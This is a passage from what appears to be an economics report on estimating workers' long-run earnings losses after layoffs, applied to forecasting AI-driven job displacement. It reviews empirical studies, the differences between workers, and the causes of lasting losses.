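Forecasters also risk double counting. Levy Yeyati's model counts people who leave the labour force for good separately from those who find new jobs. A model of this kind needs an earnings loss measured only among people who return to work. If the forecaster uses an average that includes zero earnings, the same lost years are counted twice.

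### Do employers lay off their weaker workers first?

If employers tend to lay off their less productive workers, some of the measured loss may reflect those workers' lower productivity rather than the effect of the layoff. Gibbons and Katz looked for evidence of this in *Layoffs and Lemons* (1991) by comparing workers who were laid off with workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed.

In one theory, an employer knows more about its workers' ability than other firms do. When it can choose whom to lay off, it lets the least productive go. Other firms understand this and offer laid-off workers less. When a whole plant closes, everyone loses their job, so other firms learn nothing about a worker's ability from the job loss. The theory therefore predicts that laid-off workers will be unemployed longer and earn less in their next job than workers from closed plants who had the same earnings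 before.

Gibbons and Katz tested this on the official US displaced worker surveys of January 1984 and 1986. They focused on white-collar workers, because union agreements often force employers to lay off blue-collar workers in order of seniority. Pay fell 5.5 percentage points more after layoffs than after plant closings, while pay before job loss did not differ significantly between the two groups. Laid-off workers were also unemployed for about 25 percent longer, though Gibbons and Katz attribute only part of this to the effect they were testing. The true effect on pay could be larger than 5.5 points, because a large plant closing can flood the local job market and lower the pay of the workers it displaces, which narrows the gap between the groups.

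The result may not apply to all workers. In *Displacement, Asymmetric Information, and Heterogeneous Human Capital*, Hu and Taber (2011) found the predicted difference only among white men.

A forecast has to consider why laid-off workers earn less. If employers offer Maria less because they take her layoff as a bad sign, the layoff caused that loss and the total should include it. The total should not include raises she would have missed anyway because her pay in the old job would have stagnated. The loss could therefore depend on how an insurer cuts jobs. If it closes the whole claims department, Maria's next employer learns nothing about her from the layoff. If it uses AI to shrink the department from 100 people to 60 and chooses whom to keep, the next employer may assume that she was one of the weaker workers.

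### Do surveys and records find the same people?

The reasons workers give for leaving a shrinking firm only partly match whether the contraction caused them to leave. Flaaen and colleagues estimated that the contraction caused 96 percent of the departures that workers blamed on the firm's distress, 67 percent of those they described as quitting for another job, and 77 percent of the rest. Correcting for this mismatch barely changed the estimated earnings losses.

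They then removed the earnings changes of people who would have left anyway. In their example, people who quit stable firms gain $10 on average, while people who quit shrinking firms gain $5. If half of the second group would have quit anyway and gained $10, the other half must have gained nothing on average.

The official displaced worker survey is less reliable. It asks about the previous three calendar years, whereas the survey that Flaaen and colleagues used asks about the last four months. When other researchers linked the official survey to California's earnings records, at most 14 percent of the people who appeared displaced in the records reported a displacement. Flaaen and colleagues found 55 percent in their own data, and they think poor recall explains the difference. *Estimating the "True" Cost of Job Loss* (2009), which also used linked California data, found that the two sources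 give similar losses once researchers use similar methods and correct for errors in reported pay. The corrected losses are significantly larger than those from the official survey alone, and even they may be too low. A model calibrated to the official survey alone will therefore probably understate the loss per worker.

### Small layoffs

Most of the large estimates come from studies of mass layoffs, but few job losses happen that way. Cederlöf calculates that mass layoffs accounted for about 8 percent of layoffs and dismissals in the United States between 2003 and 2012. That total includes people fired for cause, so mass layoffs must account for a somewhat larger share of displacements, but probably still a small one.

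To study smaller layoffs, Cederlöf used a Swedish law that normally requires employers to lay off their most recent hires first. Employers must also notify the public employment service of larger cuts. Using notifications from 2005 to 2015, Cederlöf ranked the workers in each workplace and occupation by length of service and compared those just on either side of the cut-off. The two groups had earned about the same before the layoffs, and the employer had little freedom to choose between them.

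Unions and employers can agree on exceptions, and the data identify the legal groups of workers only roughly, so being on the wrong side of the cut-off raised the chance of losing the job by only about 12 percentage points. People on that side earned 14,630 kronor less on average in the following year. Since this gap comes from the extra 12 percent who lost their jobs, they lost an average of about 123,000 kronor each (14,630 / 0.119), or 42 percent of what they would have earned.

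The loss shrank to 22 percent in the fifth year and about 1 percent in the seventh, but these long-run figures are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the seventh year runs from a loss of about 28 percent to a gain of about 25 percent. The estimate for the eighth year is a loss of 19 percent, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The average covers both small and large layoffs, and earnings recovered more fully after the small ones. Where the employer cut less than about 19 percent of the workplace's staff, displaced workers caught up after six or seven years. After larger cuts, they were still about 69,000 kronor a year behind in years seven to ten, or roughly a quarter of normal pay. They were also more likely to be out of work for long periods and to leave the labour force. The difference between the two halves is not quite statistically significant,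 but the difference between the smallest and largest quarters of layoffs is.

Cederlöf's result suggests that among the Pennsylvanians who left healthier firms, those who were laid off may also have recovered quickly, not just those who quit. *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market* (2023), from the Swedish research institute SNS, also concludes that the typical layoff in Sweden has no long-run effect on earnings.

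American evidence points the other way. Flaaen and colleagues found that, among people who gave the same reason for leaving, losses were similar at stable and shrinking firms. Fallick and colleagues found that losses were at least as large at healthy firms as at distressed ones. Cederlöf replies that neither study could rule out that employers making small cuts had chosen to lay off their weaker workers, and that Flaaen and colleagues excluded people with no earnings from their comparison.

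Cederlöf's design is the most convincing for the workers it covers, but it doesn't show that small American layoffs leave no lasting loss. The Swedish workers were mostly men in manufacturing, and losses in Sweden are smaller than in many other rich countries. Layoffs by seniority also give other employers little reason to think badly of the people who lose their jobs. Employers have more reason to think badly of an American claims handler whose employer chose her for dismissal.

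### Which estimate to use

The ranges below are rough judgements from these studies, for earnings about ten years after the layoff.

| What the forecaster wants to know | Suitable comparison group | Loss, as a share of earlier pay |
|---|---|---|
| What do long-tenured workers lose in a mass layoff? | People who kept their jobs at the time, whatever happened later | 10–20% |
| What does the average displaced worker lose, counting short-tenured workers and small layoffs? | The same | 5–10% |
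| What do workers lose in a small layoff at a healthy employer? | The same, or colleagues who kept their jobs | 0–10%, very uncertain |
| What do workers lose compared with a job that was safe for good? | People who stayed employed throughout | 20–25% |

A forecast of AI displacement usually adds layoffs to a job market in which people already lose work for other reasons, so it needs one of the first three rows. It also has to assume that AI doesn't change the comparison workers' pay. The choice of row has a large effect on the result. For 100,000 displaced people who each earned $50,000, a 5 percent loss is $250 million in the tenth year, and a 25 percent loss is $1.25 billion.

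Davis and von Wachter's present-value losses, including the average of 1.71 years of pre-layoff pay, already come from a looser comparison group, so a forecaster shouldn't cut them by four-fifths because of Krolikowski's result. The forecaster should reduce them if the forecast covers workers who had short tenure or lost their jobs in small layoffs.

The average loss can also be far larger than what a typical worker loses. Hanushek and colleagues built a separate comparison for each displaced worker in their German data. They found that most workers recovered quickly, and that a small number with catastrophic losses accounted for much of the average loss.

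If AI leads employers to close whole departments or lay off a large part of their staff, 10 to 20 percent is the better starting range for the long-run earnings loss of workers with at least three years in the job. If employers mostly make small cuts across many workplaces, 5 to 10 percent is more reasonable, and the lasting loss could be close to zero where displaced workers find new jobs quickly.

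## Which workers lose most?

Older and less educated workers tend to lose most, especially in manufacturing and thinly populated areas, while young graduates in cities tend to lose least. Among Swedes whose workplace closed, the tenth of workers with the highest predicted losses earned 46 percent less than expected in the first year, while the tenth with the lowest earned 6 percent less. A forecaster who knows which occupations AI will affect can therefore estimate losses more accurately by considering who works in them than by applying one average loss to everyone.

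### Ranking workers by predicted loss

Most studies compare two groups at a time, such as older and younger workers. But older workers may also have less schooling, have longer tenure and work more often in declining industries, and a simple comparison can't separate the effects of these traits. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) uses machine learning to consider them together. The 2026 version covers about 180,000 workers aged 24 to 60 who had at least three years in the job when their workplace closed between 1997 and 2014. They earned 24 percent less than similar workers at surviving workplaces in the first year and 8 percent less in the tenth.

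The method builds 2,000 decision trees. Each tree splits workers into two groups by one trait, such as whether they are over 50, using the trait and cut-off that make the two groups' losses differ most. It then splits those groups repeatedly until they are small. Combining the trees gives a predicted loss for each worker. Athey and colleagues predicted each worker's loss using only data from closures of other workplaces, to avoid mistaking chance for a pattern. They then ranked workers by predicted loss and measured how much each tenth actually lost.

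Over seven years, the hardest-hit tenth of workers lost the equivalent of 1.98 years of their earlier pay, and the least affected tenth lost 0.36. The model's ranking of workers also held for closures in 2015 and 2016, after the period used to build the model. The largest losses came mainly from not working, while workers in the middle of the ranking more often moved to lower-paid jobs.

The workers with the largest earnings losses were also the most likely to lose their jobs. The estimated risk was about 40 percent lower for the tenth with the smallest losses. The average loss from past closures therefore gives a lot of weight to vulnerable workers, and could be too high for AI displacement if AI affects a different mix of people.

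*Understanding the Heterogeneity of Earnings Losses After Job Displacement* (Gulyas and Pytka, 2019) applied a similar method to 59,144 job losses in Austrian mass layoffs between 1989 and 2009. After ten years, the quarter of workers with the largest losses still had wages about 30 percent below the comparison group's. The least affected quarter ended up with slightly higher wages than the comparison group.

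The two studies differ on which trait matters most. In Austria, the employer pay premium mattered most. With other traits held at typical values, a worker from the lowest-paying tenth of employers lost about €1,200 a year, and one from the highest-paying tenth lost almost €8,500. In Sweden, age mattered most and the pay premium mattered much less. Gulyas and Pytka suggest this is because long-run losses come mostly from lower wages in Austria and mostly from lost work in Sweden. Their sample probably adds to the difference. They left out workers over 50, as well as years in which a person was neither employed nor registered as unemployed, so they missed many people who had stopped working.

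The wide variation that Hanushek and colleagues found among similar German workers is compatible with the Swedish results, because those are averages for groups of thousands of people. The typical worker in the German study lost only about three months' pay over five years, and nearly a quarter earned more than if they had kept their job, according to IZA World of Labor's *Job loss is not always a disaster*.

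### Age and missed raises

In Sweden, the oldest 5 percent of displaced workers lost 43 percent of their earnings in the first year, compared with 22 percent for displaced workers chosen at random. Much of the difference arises because older workers have more trouble finding another job. In Austria, workers approaching 50 lost about three times as many days of work as those under 35, but once they were back at work, their wages were down only slightly more, by 13 percent rather than 10.

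Young workers can lose through slower pay growth rather than a lasting pay cut. *The Long-Term Costs of Job Displacement for Young Adult Workers* (Kletzer and Fairlie, 2003) followed Americans who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979. Displaced men's average earnings rose by a third in five years, from $17,264 in the year they lost their jobs to $23,021 (in 1993 dollars), but the earnings of similar men who kept their jobs rose faster. After five years, displaced men earned about 8 percent less than expected, and displaced women about 11 percent less. (The published text gives 9 and 12.5 percent because it converts the logarithmic estimates in a way that overstates declines.) The estimate for women is too imprecise to rule out zero loss. Both estimates may be too high, because the comparison group included only people who never lost a job during the survey.

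Almost all of this loss comes from raises the young workers didn't get. The same would be true for a programmer who loses their first job to AI.

Researchers disagree about whether losses simply rise with age. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bartal and colleagues that found a U-shaped pattern across age groups. It also points out that a small loss early in a career can add up over time. For example, a 60-year-old who loses 40 percent of pay each year until retiring at 65 would lose 2 years of pay in total, while a 25-year-old who loses 8 percent each year for 40 years would lose 3.2. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the older worker's loss is larger, at 1.8 years of pay compared with 1.4.

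Forty years of losses is probably too pessimistic for the younger worker. Kletzer and Fairlie note that Jacobson and colleagues found signs that Pennsylvania workers born in the 1950s would catch up within nine years. If so, older workers lose more by either measure.

### Tenure, education and sex

Simple comparisons in Sweden and Austria show larger losses for workers with longer tenure. But when Gulyas and Pytka held other traits constant, going from the shortest to the longest tenure in their sample changed the wage loss by less than 3 percentage points. The larger losses of long-tenured workers seem to come mostly from other differences, such as how well their employers pay.

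A forecaster who knows only how long workers have held their jobs should still use the larger difference from the simple comparison, because it includes the effects of whatever tends to go with long tenure. That would be a mistake for a forecaster with more information, such as how well each employer pays. Claims handlers who have spent 20 years at an insurer with ordinary pay may lose much less than steelworkers who have spent 20 years at a mill with very high pay. Neither study covers new hires, since the Austrian sample included only workers with more than two years in the job and the Swedish one only those with at least three.

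In Sweden, laid-off workers with more schooling had smaller earnings losses at every age. Young workers with at least a bachelor's degree lost less than 10 percent of their earnings in the first year, while older workers who hadn't finished high school lost over 40 percent. However, Manning and Aguirre cite a 2018 study by Braga in which wages fell 20 percent for workers with a bachelor's degree but only 3 percent for high school dropouts.

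Both results may be right, because wages can be measured only for people who have found work, whereas Athey and colleagues counted people without work as earning zero. Education could make it easier to find a job while leaving people with more pay to lose when they change jobs. The Austrian results fit this explanation. Workers whose own skills had earned them the highest pay lost about 15 percent in wages, compared with 7.5 percent for those whose skills had earned them the lowest, but they lost slightly fewer days of work.

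The gap between men's and women's losses depends on where they work. In Sweden the gap was small overall, but only because women more often worked in places and industries where losses were small. The model predicted larger losses for women than for men in the same job market. In Austria, men and women with similar traits lost about the same amount of work, but women's wages fell by an extra 2.5 percent because they moved to lower-paying employers. Gulyas and Pytka note that a German study found a large gap, so no single adjustment for sex would suit every country.

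### Where people live and what they have saved

Athey and colleagues ranked Swedish local job markets by how much displaced workers lost, after adjusting for differences between the workers. The quarter of markets with the smallest losses was about seven times as densely populated as the quarter with the largest, and its unemployment rate was 6 percent, compared with 10 percent. Location mattered most for workers who were already likely to lose a lot. Very few displaced workers moved to a new area for work, even among those with the largest losses.

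In Austria, by contrast, local unemployment made almost no difference to earnings losses once other traits were held constant. Gulyas and Pytka also attribute over 90 percent of the extra loss in recessions to differences in who loses their job, rather than to the recession itself. This is a reason to be cautious about adding a large recession penalty to a forecast that already accounts for workers' traits.

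Savings affect how well people cope with a loss more than they affect its size, so a forecast of hardship has to account for them even though a forecast of lost earnings can leave them out. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2007 study by Card and colleagues in which severance pay worth two months' earnings allowed people to search longer but didn't lead to meaningfully higher wages. Another study they cite found that Danish households cut their spending by only 30 percent of the income they lost, partly because they drew on savings. Taxes and benefits help too, and in Sweden they absorbed 71 percent of the first-year loss for the hardest-hit tenth of workers and around half for the least affected.

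### An index of adaptive capacity

Manning and Aguirre, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, used findings like these to rank 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the US workforce, by adaptive capacity. They define this as workers' ability to change jobs with as little harm as possible if they are displaced. It differs from the adjustment capacity in Levy Yeyati's model, which is a trait of employers and training systems.

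The index has four components:

- Savings: the median worker's wealth, excluding equity in homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt. The index uses the logarithm of this amount.
- Transferable skills: how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations.
- Local density: the average number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work, also as a logarithm.
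- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The skills component gives more weight to occupations that employ many people or that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow:

Transferabilityᵢ = Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)sᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between occupations i and j, Eⱼ is current employment in occupation j, and gⱼ is its projected growth from 2024 to 2034. Manning and Aguirre then express each component as a number of standard deviations from the average worker's occupation and give all four equal weight:

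Combined score = (savings + skills + density − share aged 55 or over) / 4

Finally, they convert the combined score into a percentile. A score of 14 means an occupation ranks above occupations employing 14 percent of workers.

Workers in occupations with high AI exposure also tend to have a high capacity to adapt to job displacement, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity is 0.50. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. But 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce in the sample, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and about 86 percent of them are women.

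| Highly exposed occupation | Exposure score | Adaptive capacity score | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 54 | 30 | 229,000 |
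| Software testers and quality assurance analysts | 60 | 97 | 200,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

Ten occupations make up the 6.1 million, and general office clerks and secretaries account for more than two-thirds of that total. The total is sensitive to the cut-off. Insurance claims clerks, probably the closest match to Maria's job, score 30, so they narrowly miss the bottom quarter. Raising the cut-off from 25 to 30 would add them, along with receptionists and two smaller occupations, and bring the total to about 7.4 million.

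Manning and Aguirre's index doesn't predict who will lose a job, and its scores can't be converted into dollars. Secretaries score less than half as much as claims clerks but wouldn't necessarily lose twice as much. Manning and Aguirre weighted the components equally for simplicity rather than estimating how much each affects earnings, so savings count as much as age, even though evidence that savings raise later pay is weak. Clerical workers were still worse placed than professionals when they built the index in other ways, but the scores of individual occupations are less reliable than this broad pattern.

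People in the same occupation also get the same score even when their prospects differ. A 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco with varied experience has better prospects than a 56-year-old network architect who has spent a whole career at one small firm in a smaller market. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues also warn that the underlying evidence comes mostly from local layoffs. If AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of jobs available may matter more than workers' own traits.

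### Factory workers, clerks and software developers

Group averages are more useful than index scores for estimating losses. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the first-year loss for three groups of US workers and uses the closest Swedish group for each. The pay figures are round numbers chosen for the example.

| Workers | Assumed pay | Swedish group used | Loss, year 1 | Loss per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
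| Factory workers with at least three years in the job | $55,000 | Manufacturing workers | 33% | $18,150 |
| Clerical workers | $45,000 | All displaced workers | 22% | $9,900 |
| Software developers | $130,000 | Young graduates | 10% | $13,000 |

If 700 clerical workers and 300 developers lose their jobs, the average loss is $10,830. At the factory workers' loss rate of 33 percent, it would be $23,265, more than twice as much. Developers have the smallest percentage loss but lose more dollars than clerical workers because their pay is higher.

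The clerical figure is the least certain, because Athey and colleagues don't report a separate loss for clerical workers. Many US clerical workers are older, and the oldest quarter of the Swedish sample lost 33 percent. Applying that rate would raise the clerical loss to $14,850. Ten percent is also too low for many older developers. Both figures come from a period when other employers were still hiring for this work. Swedish workers lost more in industries where employment was falling, both in manufacturing and outside it, so a lasting decline in clerical work or programming would probably increase the losses.

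## Why do earnings stay low for years?

Economists give four main reasons why laid-off workers' earnings stay low. Workers may lose an employer pay premium, lose a job that suited them especially well, or no longer use skills specific to their old occupation. Many also take insecure jobs and are soon unemployed again. Estimates of how much each cause matters differ widely. Lost employer pay premiums explain about three-quarters of the fall in wages in Germany, but only 17 percent of the losses in Washington State.

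Earnings losses from past layoffs are a guide to losses from AI only if they have the same cause. Suppose Maria, the claims handler, earns $6,000 a year less in her new job because her old insurer paid everyone $6,000 above the going rate. She would lose that money after any layoff. Now suppose instead that all insurers pay the same, and she earns $6,000 less because she has become a receptionist. Most claims handlers can avoid that loss while other insurers are still hiring, but most can't if AI takes over claims work everywhere. A forecaster who knows only the size of the loss can't tell which case applies.

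### How economists separate the causes

To measure employer pay premiums, economists split each worker's pay into parts:

log payᵢₜ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is the part of pay that worker i would take to any employer, and ψⱼ is the premium at employer j. Xᵢₜ covers traits that change over time, such as age, and εᵢₜ is the rest. We can separate α from ψ because some people change employers. If workers who move from insurer A to insurer B usually lose 8 percent, and those who move the other way usually gain about as much, A pays the higher premium. A displaced worker's lost premium is ψ at the old employer minus ψ at the new one. Estimates of ψ are less reliable for small employers, because few people move in or out of them.

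A good match between worker and job can also raise pay. Maria might be unusually good at the shipping claims her insurer specialises in, and so be worth more there than anywhere else. Unlike an employer pay premium, which the insurer would pay to almost anyone it hired, this extra pay depends on how well Maria suits the job. Economists can measure the value of a match by adding a term to the equation for each pairing of worker and employer. But that term also picks up other things that change with the job, such as the worker's occupation.

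The usual test of the role of occupation-specific skills compares displaced workers who return to their old occupation with those who enter a new one. This comparison can mislead because those who return may be more capable.

The remaining cause is losing one's place on the job ladder, the series of moves that takes people to better-paid and safer jobs over a career. A layoff can send someone back to the bottom. Researchers study this by tracking how long people are out of work and how often they lose later jobs. This cause overlaps with the others, since a worker who falls down the ladder often ends up with a lower premium and a poorer match. The shares that different studies attribute to each cause therefore can't be added up.

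### Hours and pay in Washington State

Most American earnings records don't show whether someone earns less because they work fewer hours or because they are paid less per hour. Washington's do, because the state uses hours worked to decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) uses these records to study layoffs during the Great Recession.

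Lachowska and colleagues followed people who had worked for the same employer from 2002 to 2007 and left around a mass layoff in 2008–2010. In the 2017 draft, the main sample had 3,032 displaced workers, all of whom had claimed unemployment benefits at some point. After five years, these displaced workers earned 16 percent less than the comparison group. That group included only workers who stayed with one employer through 2014, which makes the losses look larger. Losses were somewhat smaller with a broader comparison group.

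In the first year, almost all of the loss came from working fewer hours. Hours then partly recovered, but hourly pay, which had dropped at the time of the layoff, hardly rose again. The published version concludes that lower hourly pay was the main source of the losses. Its exact share is less certain, since the draft's introduction attributes 55 percent of the loss after five years to hourly pay, while the abstract gives 40 percent.

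In their published paper, Lachowska and colleagues attribute only 17 percent of the losses to lost employer pay premiums. Their draft had put the share at 11 percent of lost earnings and about 25 percent of the fall in hourly pay. Seventy percent of displaced workers moved to employers that paid the same premium or a higher one, but their hourly pay fell substantially. Lachowska and colleagues attribute more than half of the fall in hourly pay to the loss of good matches between workers and employers.

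Some of the loss attributed to these matches may come from occupation-specific skills, which matters for forecasting AI displacement. Washington's pay records list the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation. If a claims handler becomes a receptionist at an equally generous employer, the fall in pay would look like a lost match, even if it happened because nobody needed a claims handler.

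### Why premiums matter more in Germany

*The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2023) reaches a very different conclusion for West German men. The 2022 working-paper version covers men with at least three years in the job who left workplaces with 50 or more employees during mass layoffs or closures. Their daily wages fell by 8 to 9 percent at first and were still about 6 percent lower in the long run. The pay premium at their employers also fell by about 6 percent and barely recovered in 15 years.

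How much the men lost depended on where they had worked before. The 20 percent who came from the lowest-paying employers lost no premium and had no lasting fall in wages. The 20 percent who came from the highest-paying employers lost a premium worth roughly 10 percent of their pay or more, and their wages hardly recovered. Gulyas and Pytka's results from Austria fit this pattern, because the old employer's premium mattered more than any other trait.

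To find out why Washington was different, Schmieder and colleagues sorted employers in both places into five groups by premium. This gave 25 kinds of move, such as from the highest-premium group to the middle one. They then recalculated each place's result as if its workers had made the other place's mix of moves.

| Place | Share of wage loss explained by premiums, actual mix of moves | Share with the other place's mix of moves |
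|---|---|---|
| Germany | About 75% | About 50% |
| Washington | About 15% | Just over 30% |

The mix of moves accounts for 15 to 25 points of the 60-point difference. More of the Washington workers had lost jobs at employers with low premiums, so they had less premium to lose. One likely reason is that the 50-employee minimum applied to whole firms in Washington but to each workplace in Germany, so the Washington sample could include small branches of restaurant and retail chains.

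The rest of the difference between Germany and Washington arises among workers who made the same kind of move. Germans who moved to a higher-premium employer generally got a raise, while similar workers in Washington often took a pay cut or gained much less. In Washington, workers who left low-paying employers also lost far more than the change in premium would predict. Schmieder and colleagues think the unusually deep 2008 recession may be part of the reason. If so, Washington may be the better guide to a period when AI displaces many people while few employers are hiring.

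Recessions made the German losses larger too. Wages three years after a layoff were 7 percent lower on average, but about 13 percent lower when national unemployment had risen by two percentage points in the year of the layoff. About half of this extra loss came from displaced workers taking jobs at lower-paying employers. The employers that laid people off in recessions had not paid unusually well, so this part of the loss reflected a change in which employers were hiring.

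The German study also found that these causes overlap. The change in employer pay premium and a few basic facts about the worker explained 34 percent of the variation in short-term losses. Without the change in premium, all the other measures, including time out of work and changes of occupation or industry, explained 22 percent. Everything together explained 37 percent, so the move to a lower-paying employer accounts for most of the variation that the other measures explain.

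Forecasting earnings losses from AI therefore requires knowing how well the affected employers pay. Displaced workers in the German study came disproportionately from high-premium employers. If AI displaces people in one occupation across all kinds of employers, the average lost premium should be smaller than in that study. But the German workers who had no lasting loss were usually looking for work when other employers still needed people in their occupation.

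### Moving to a lower-paid occupation

In the United States, laid-off workers who change occupation lose the most pay. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2022) uses the official displaced worker surveys from 1984 to 2018 to compare the old and new weekly pay of 24,920 people who lost a full-time job and found another. With detailed occupation codes, people who lost their jobs in an expansion earned about 4 percent less in the new job if they stayed in the same occupation and about 10 percent less if they changed. With broader codes, the figures were about 5 and 11 percent. Between 45 and 67 percent of the workers changed occupation, depending on the codes used.

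These figures compare only old and new pay, so they leave out missed raises. The difference between the two groups is therefore more informative than either loss alone. Huckfeldt found that the extra loss fell entirely on people who had moved to lower-paid occupations. People who had moved to higher-paid occupations lost slightly less than those who stayed in the same occupation.

Huckfeldt also found a lasting difference in a separate survey that followed people for longer. The earnings of those who stayed in their occupation recovered within four years, while those who changed were still well behind after ten. Nedelkoska and colleagues found a similar result, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. Fifteen years after a layoff, people who had changed occupation earned 16.5 percent less than they would have in their old one. Displaced workers were also 11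 to 12 times as likely to change occupation as similar workers who had kept their jobs.

To explain these findings, Huckfeldt proposes a model in which employers hire selectively for skilled jobs. Unemployed workers whose skills fall below the employers' threshold look for lower-paid work that doesn't use those skills. In recessions, employers raise the threshold, so more people have to look for lower-paid work. The model reproduces both the size of the losses and their increase in recessions, which the models Davis and von Wachter tested could not do.

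If AI removes the demand for an occupation, displaced workers who would have returned to it must change occupation too. Suppose half of displaced workers normally change occupation and initially lose 10 percent of their earnings, while the rest lose 4 percent. The average loss is 7 percent. If nobody can return and the loss from changing occupation stays at 10 percent, the average rises to 10 percent. The loss from changing will probably be larger, because the people who now have to change include those with the most to lose from leaving.

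### When the old occupation requires new skills

Technology can keep people out of their old occupation even when that occupation still has plenty of jobs. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used a database of nearly all online vacancies to measure each occupation's exposure to technological change. Their measure was the change between 2007 and 2017 in the share of the occupation's job ads that required computer or software skills. If 30 percent of ads for claims handlers required such skills in 2007 and 55 percent did in 2017, the occupation's exposure would be 25 percentage points.

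They then linked this measure to the official displaced worker survey. Earnings fell most for people displaced from the occupations whose requirements were changing fastest. According to the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, a summary for general readers, workers who left those occupations account for this result. Overall, Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in displaced workers' earnings to technological change.

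This doesn't mean that technology caused 45 percent of layoffs. A worker can keep doing a job in the old way for as long as it lasts, then lose it because the employer goes bankrupt and find that other employers now want skills the worker doesn't have.

Braxton and Taska, in their *Online Appendix* (2022), set out a simple model of how this happens. There are two occupations, and the better-paid one requires more skill. New technology raises both its pay and the skill it requires. Displaced workers who meet the new requirement return at higher pay, and the rest move to the lower-paid occupation. On average, displaced workers lose if

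π > γ / (η + γ)

Here π is the share of displaced workers who don't meet the new requirement, γ is the percentage raise for those who return, and η is the percentage pay cut for those who can't. Suppose the new version of the job pays 10 percent more than the old one and the other occupation pays 30 percent less. Displaced workers then lose on average if more than a quarter of them (10/40) can't return. If 40 percent can't return, the average loss is 6 percent.

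The 45 percent estimate comes from occupations that, on average, stayed about the same size and where earnings rose somewhat faster than elsewhere. Employers still wanted workers in those occupations, but with different skills. If AI does most of the work, there may be no new version of the job to return to. If so, π in the model would be 1, the average loss in the example would rise from 6 percent to 30 percent, and retraining for the old occupation would no longer help.

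Job ads show what employers ask for, which may differ from what workers do. *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ivanov, 2024) instead uses German surveys in which people named their main task at work. For each worker, it measures how much the mix of tasks in their occupation changed between the year they entered it and the year before their workplace closed. Workers whose occupations had changed most lost up to 90 percent more in earnings than similar workers whose occupations had hardly changed.

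Longer unemployment and more frequent changes of occupation explain most of the extra loss. Workers who returned to their old occupation had no systematic penalty from changes in its tasks. The study is a preliminary draft, but its results are consistent with Braxton and Taska's finding that the main damage comes from failing to return to the old occupation.

### What it costs to change occupation

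Some economists infer the cost of changing occupation from how few people move to similar occupations that pay much more. Traiberman (2015), in *Quantifying the Distributional Implications of Trade*, applied this reasoning to Danish records with more than 2 million observations a year. In his model, workers weigh the pay and other benefits of each occupation against the cost of moving there, which depends on how different the tasks are. He estimates that the median cost is about ten years' income and that it rises with age. Changing sector but not occupation costs about a third as much as changing occupation within a sector.

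A forecaster shouldn't add ten years' income to each displaced worker's loss. The estimate includes search and retraining, but it also depends on how the model treats workers' preferences. It is a median over all possible moves, and the people who actually move tend to be those who find it unusually easy at the time. The estimate is more useful for predicting how many people will change occupation, and which occupations they will choose, than for calculating how much they will lose.

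Traiberman's comparison of sectors and occupations is still relevant to AI. When an insurer closes, a claims handler can look for similar work at a hospital or a bank. If AI does that work in every sector, the claims handler has to change occupation, which is more costly than changing sector. Traiberman found that workers mostly move among a few similar occupations, where wages tend to rise and fall together. AI that can handle insurance claims can probably also do much of the work in those occupations. Even where it can't, displaced workers add to the competition for the jobs they move into, as Koca (2025) points out.

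### Insecure jobs and time out of work

Laid-off workers can keep losing earnings after they find work because new jobs are less secure. Stevens' results suggest that later layoffs cause much of the long-run loss. In *Searching for Job Security and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Jarosch uses German data to build a model in which jobs differ in security as well as pay. People coming out of unemployment often start in jobs that are likely to end soon. They move to safer jobs over time, but another layoff makes them start again, and they miss out on the skills and raises they would have gained by working. One layoff can therefore reduce earnings for many years, even if each spell of unemployment is short.

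Time out of work itself also keeps earnings low. Schmieder and colleagues found that German men who found a new job immediately earned about 5 percent less at first but recovered most of that loss. Men who were out of work for one to three months initially earned about 10 percent less, and their wages were still about 6 percent lower after five years. Longer spells led to larger and more lasting losses.

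Earlier German research, which Schmieder and colleagues cite, found that time out of work itself reduces later wages, beyond any tendency for people with poor prospects to take longer to find work. About half of the relationship arises because people who have been out of work longer find jobs at lower-paying employers.

AI could strengthen this cause in two ways. Job searches may take longer when employers no longer place much value on a worker's experience. Displaced workers may also move into the jobs that employers automate next. If Maria becomes a receptionist and employers then automate reception work, she would have to leave a second occupation with little tenure and few savings left. A claims handler who retrains as a nurse would face much less risk of a second layoff.

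### Which causes carry over to AI

The ratings below are judgements based on studies of older layoffs. They apply to a scenario in which AI removes most of the demand for one occupation while employers keep hiring in many others. Each rating compares the average worker displaced in that scenario with the workers in past mass-layoff studies.

| Cause of the loss | Weaker, similar or stronger with AI? | Why |
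|---|---|---|
| Losing an employer pay premium | Weaker | Many workers in past studies came from employers that paid very well. AI could displace people at employers of all kinds, and those with ordinary pay have no premium to lose. For someone at a high-paying firm, the loss would be similar. |
| Losing a good match between worker and job | Similar | Any layoff ends the match. Finding a new one may take longer in an unfamiliar occupation, but it remains possible while other employers are hiring. |
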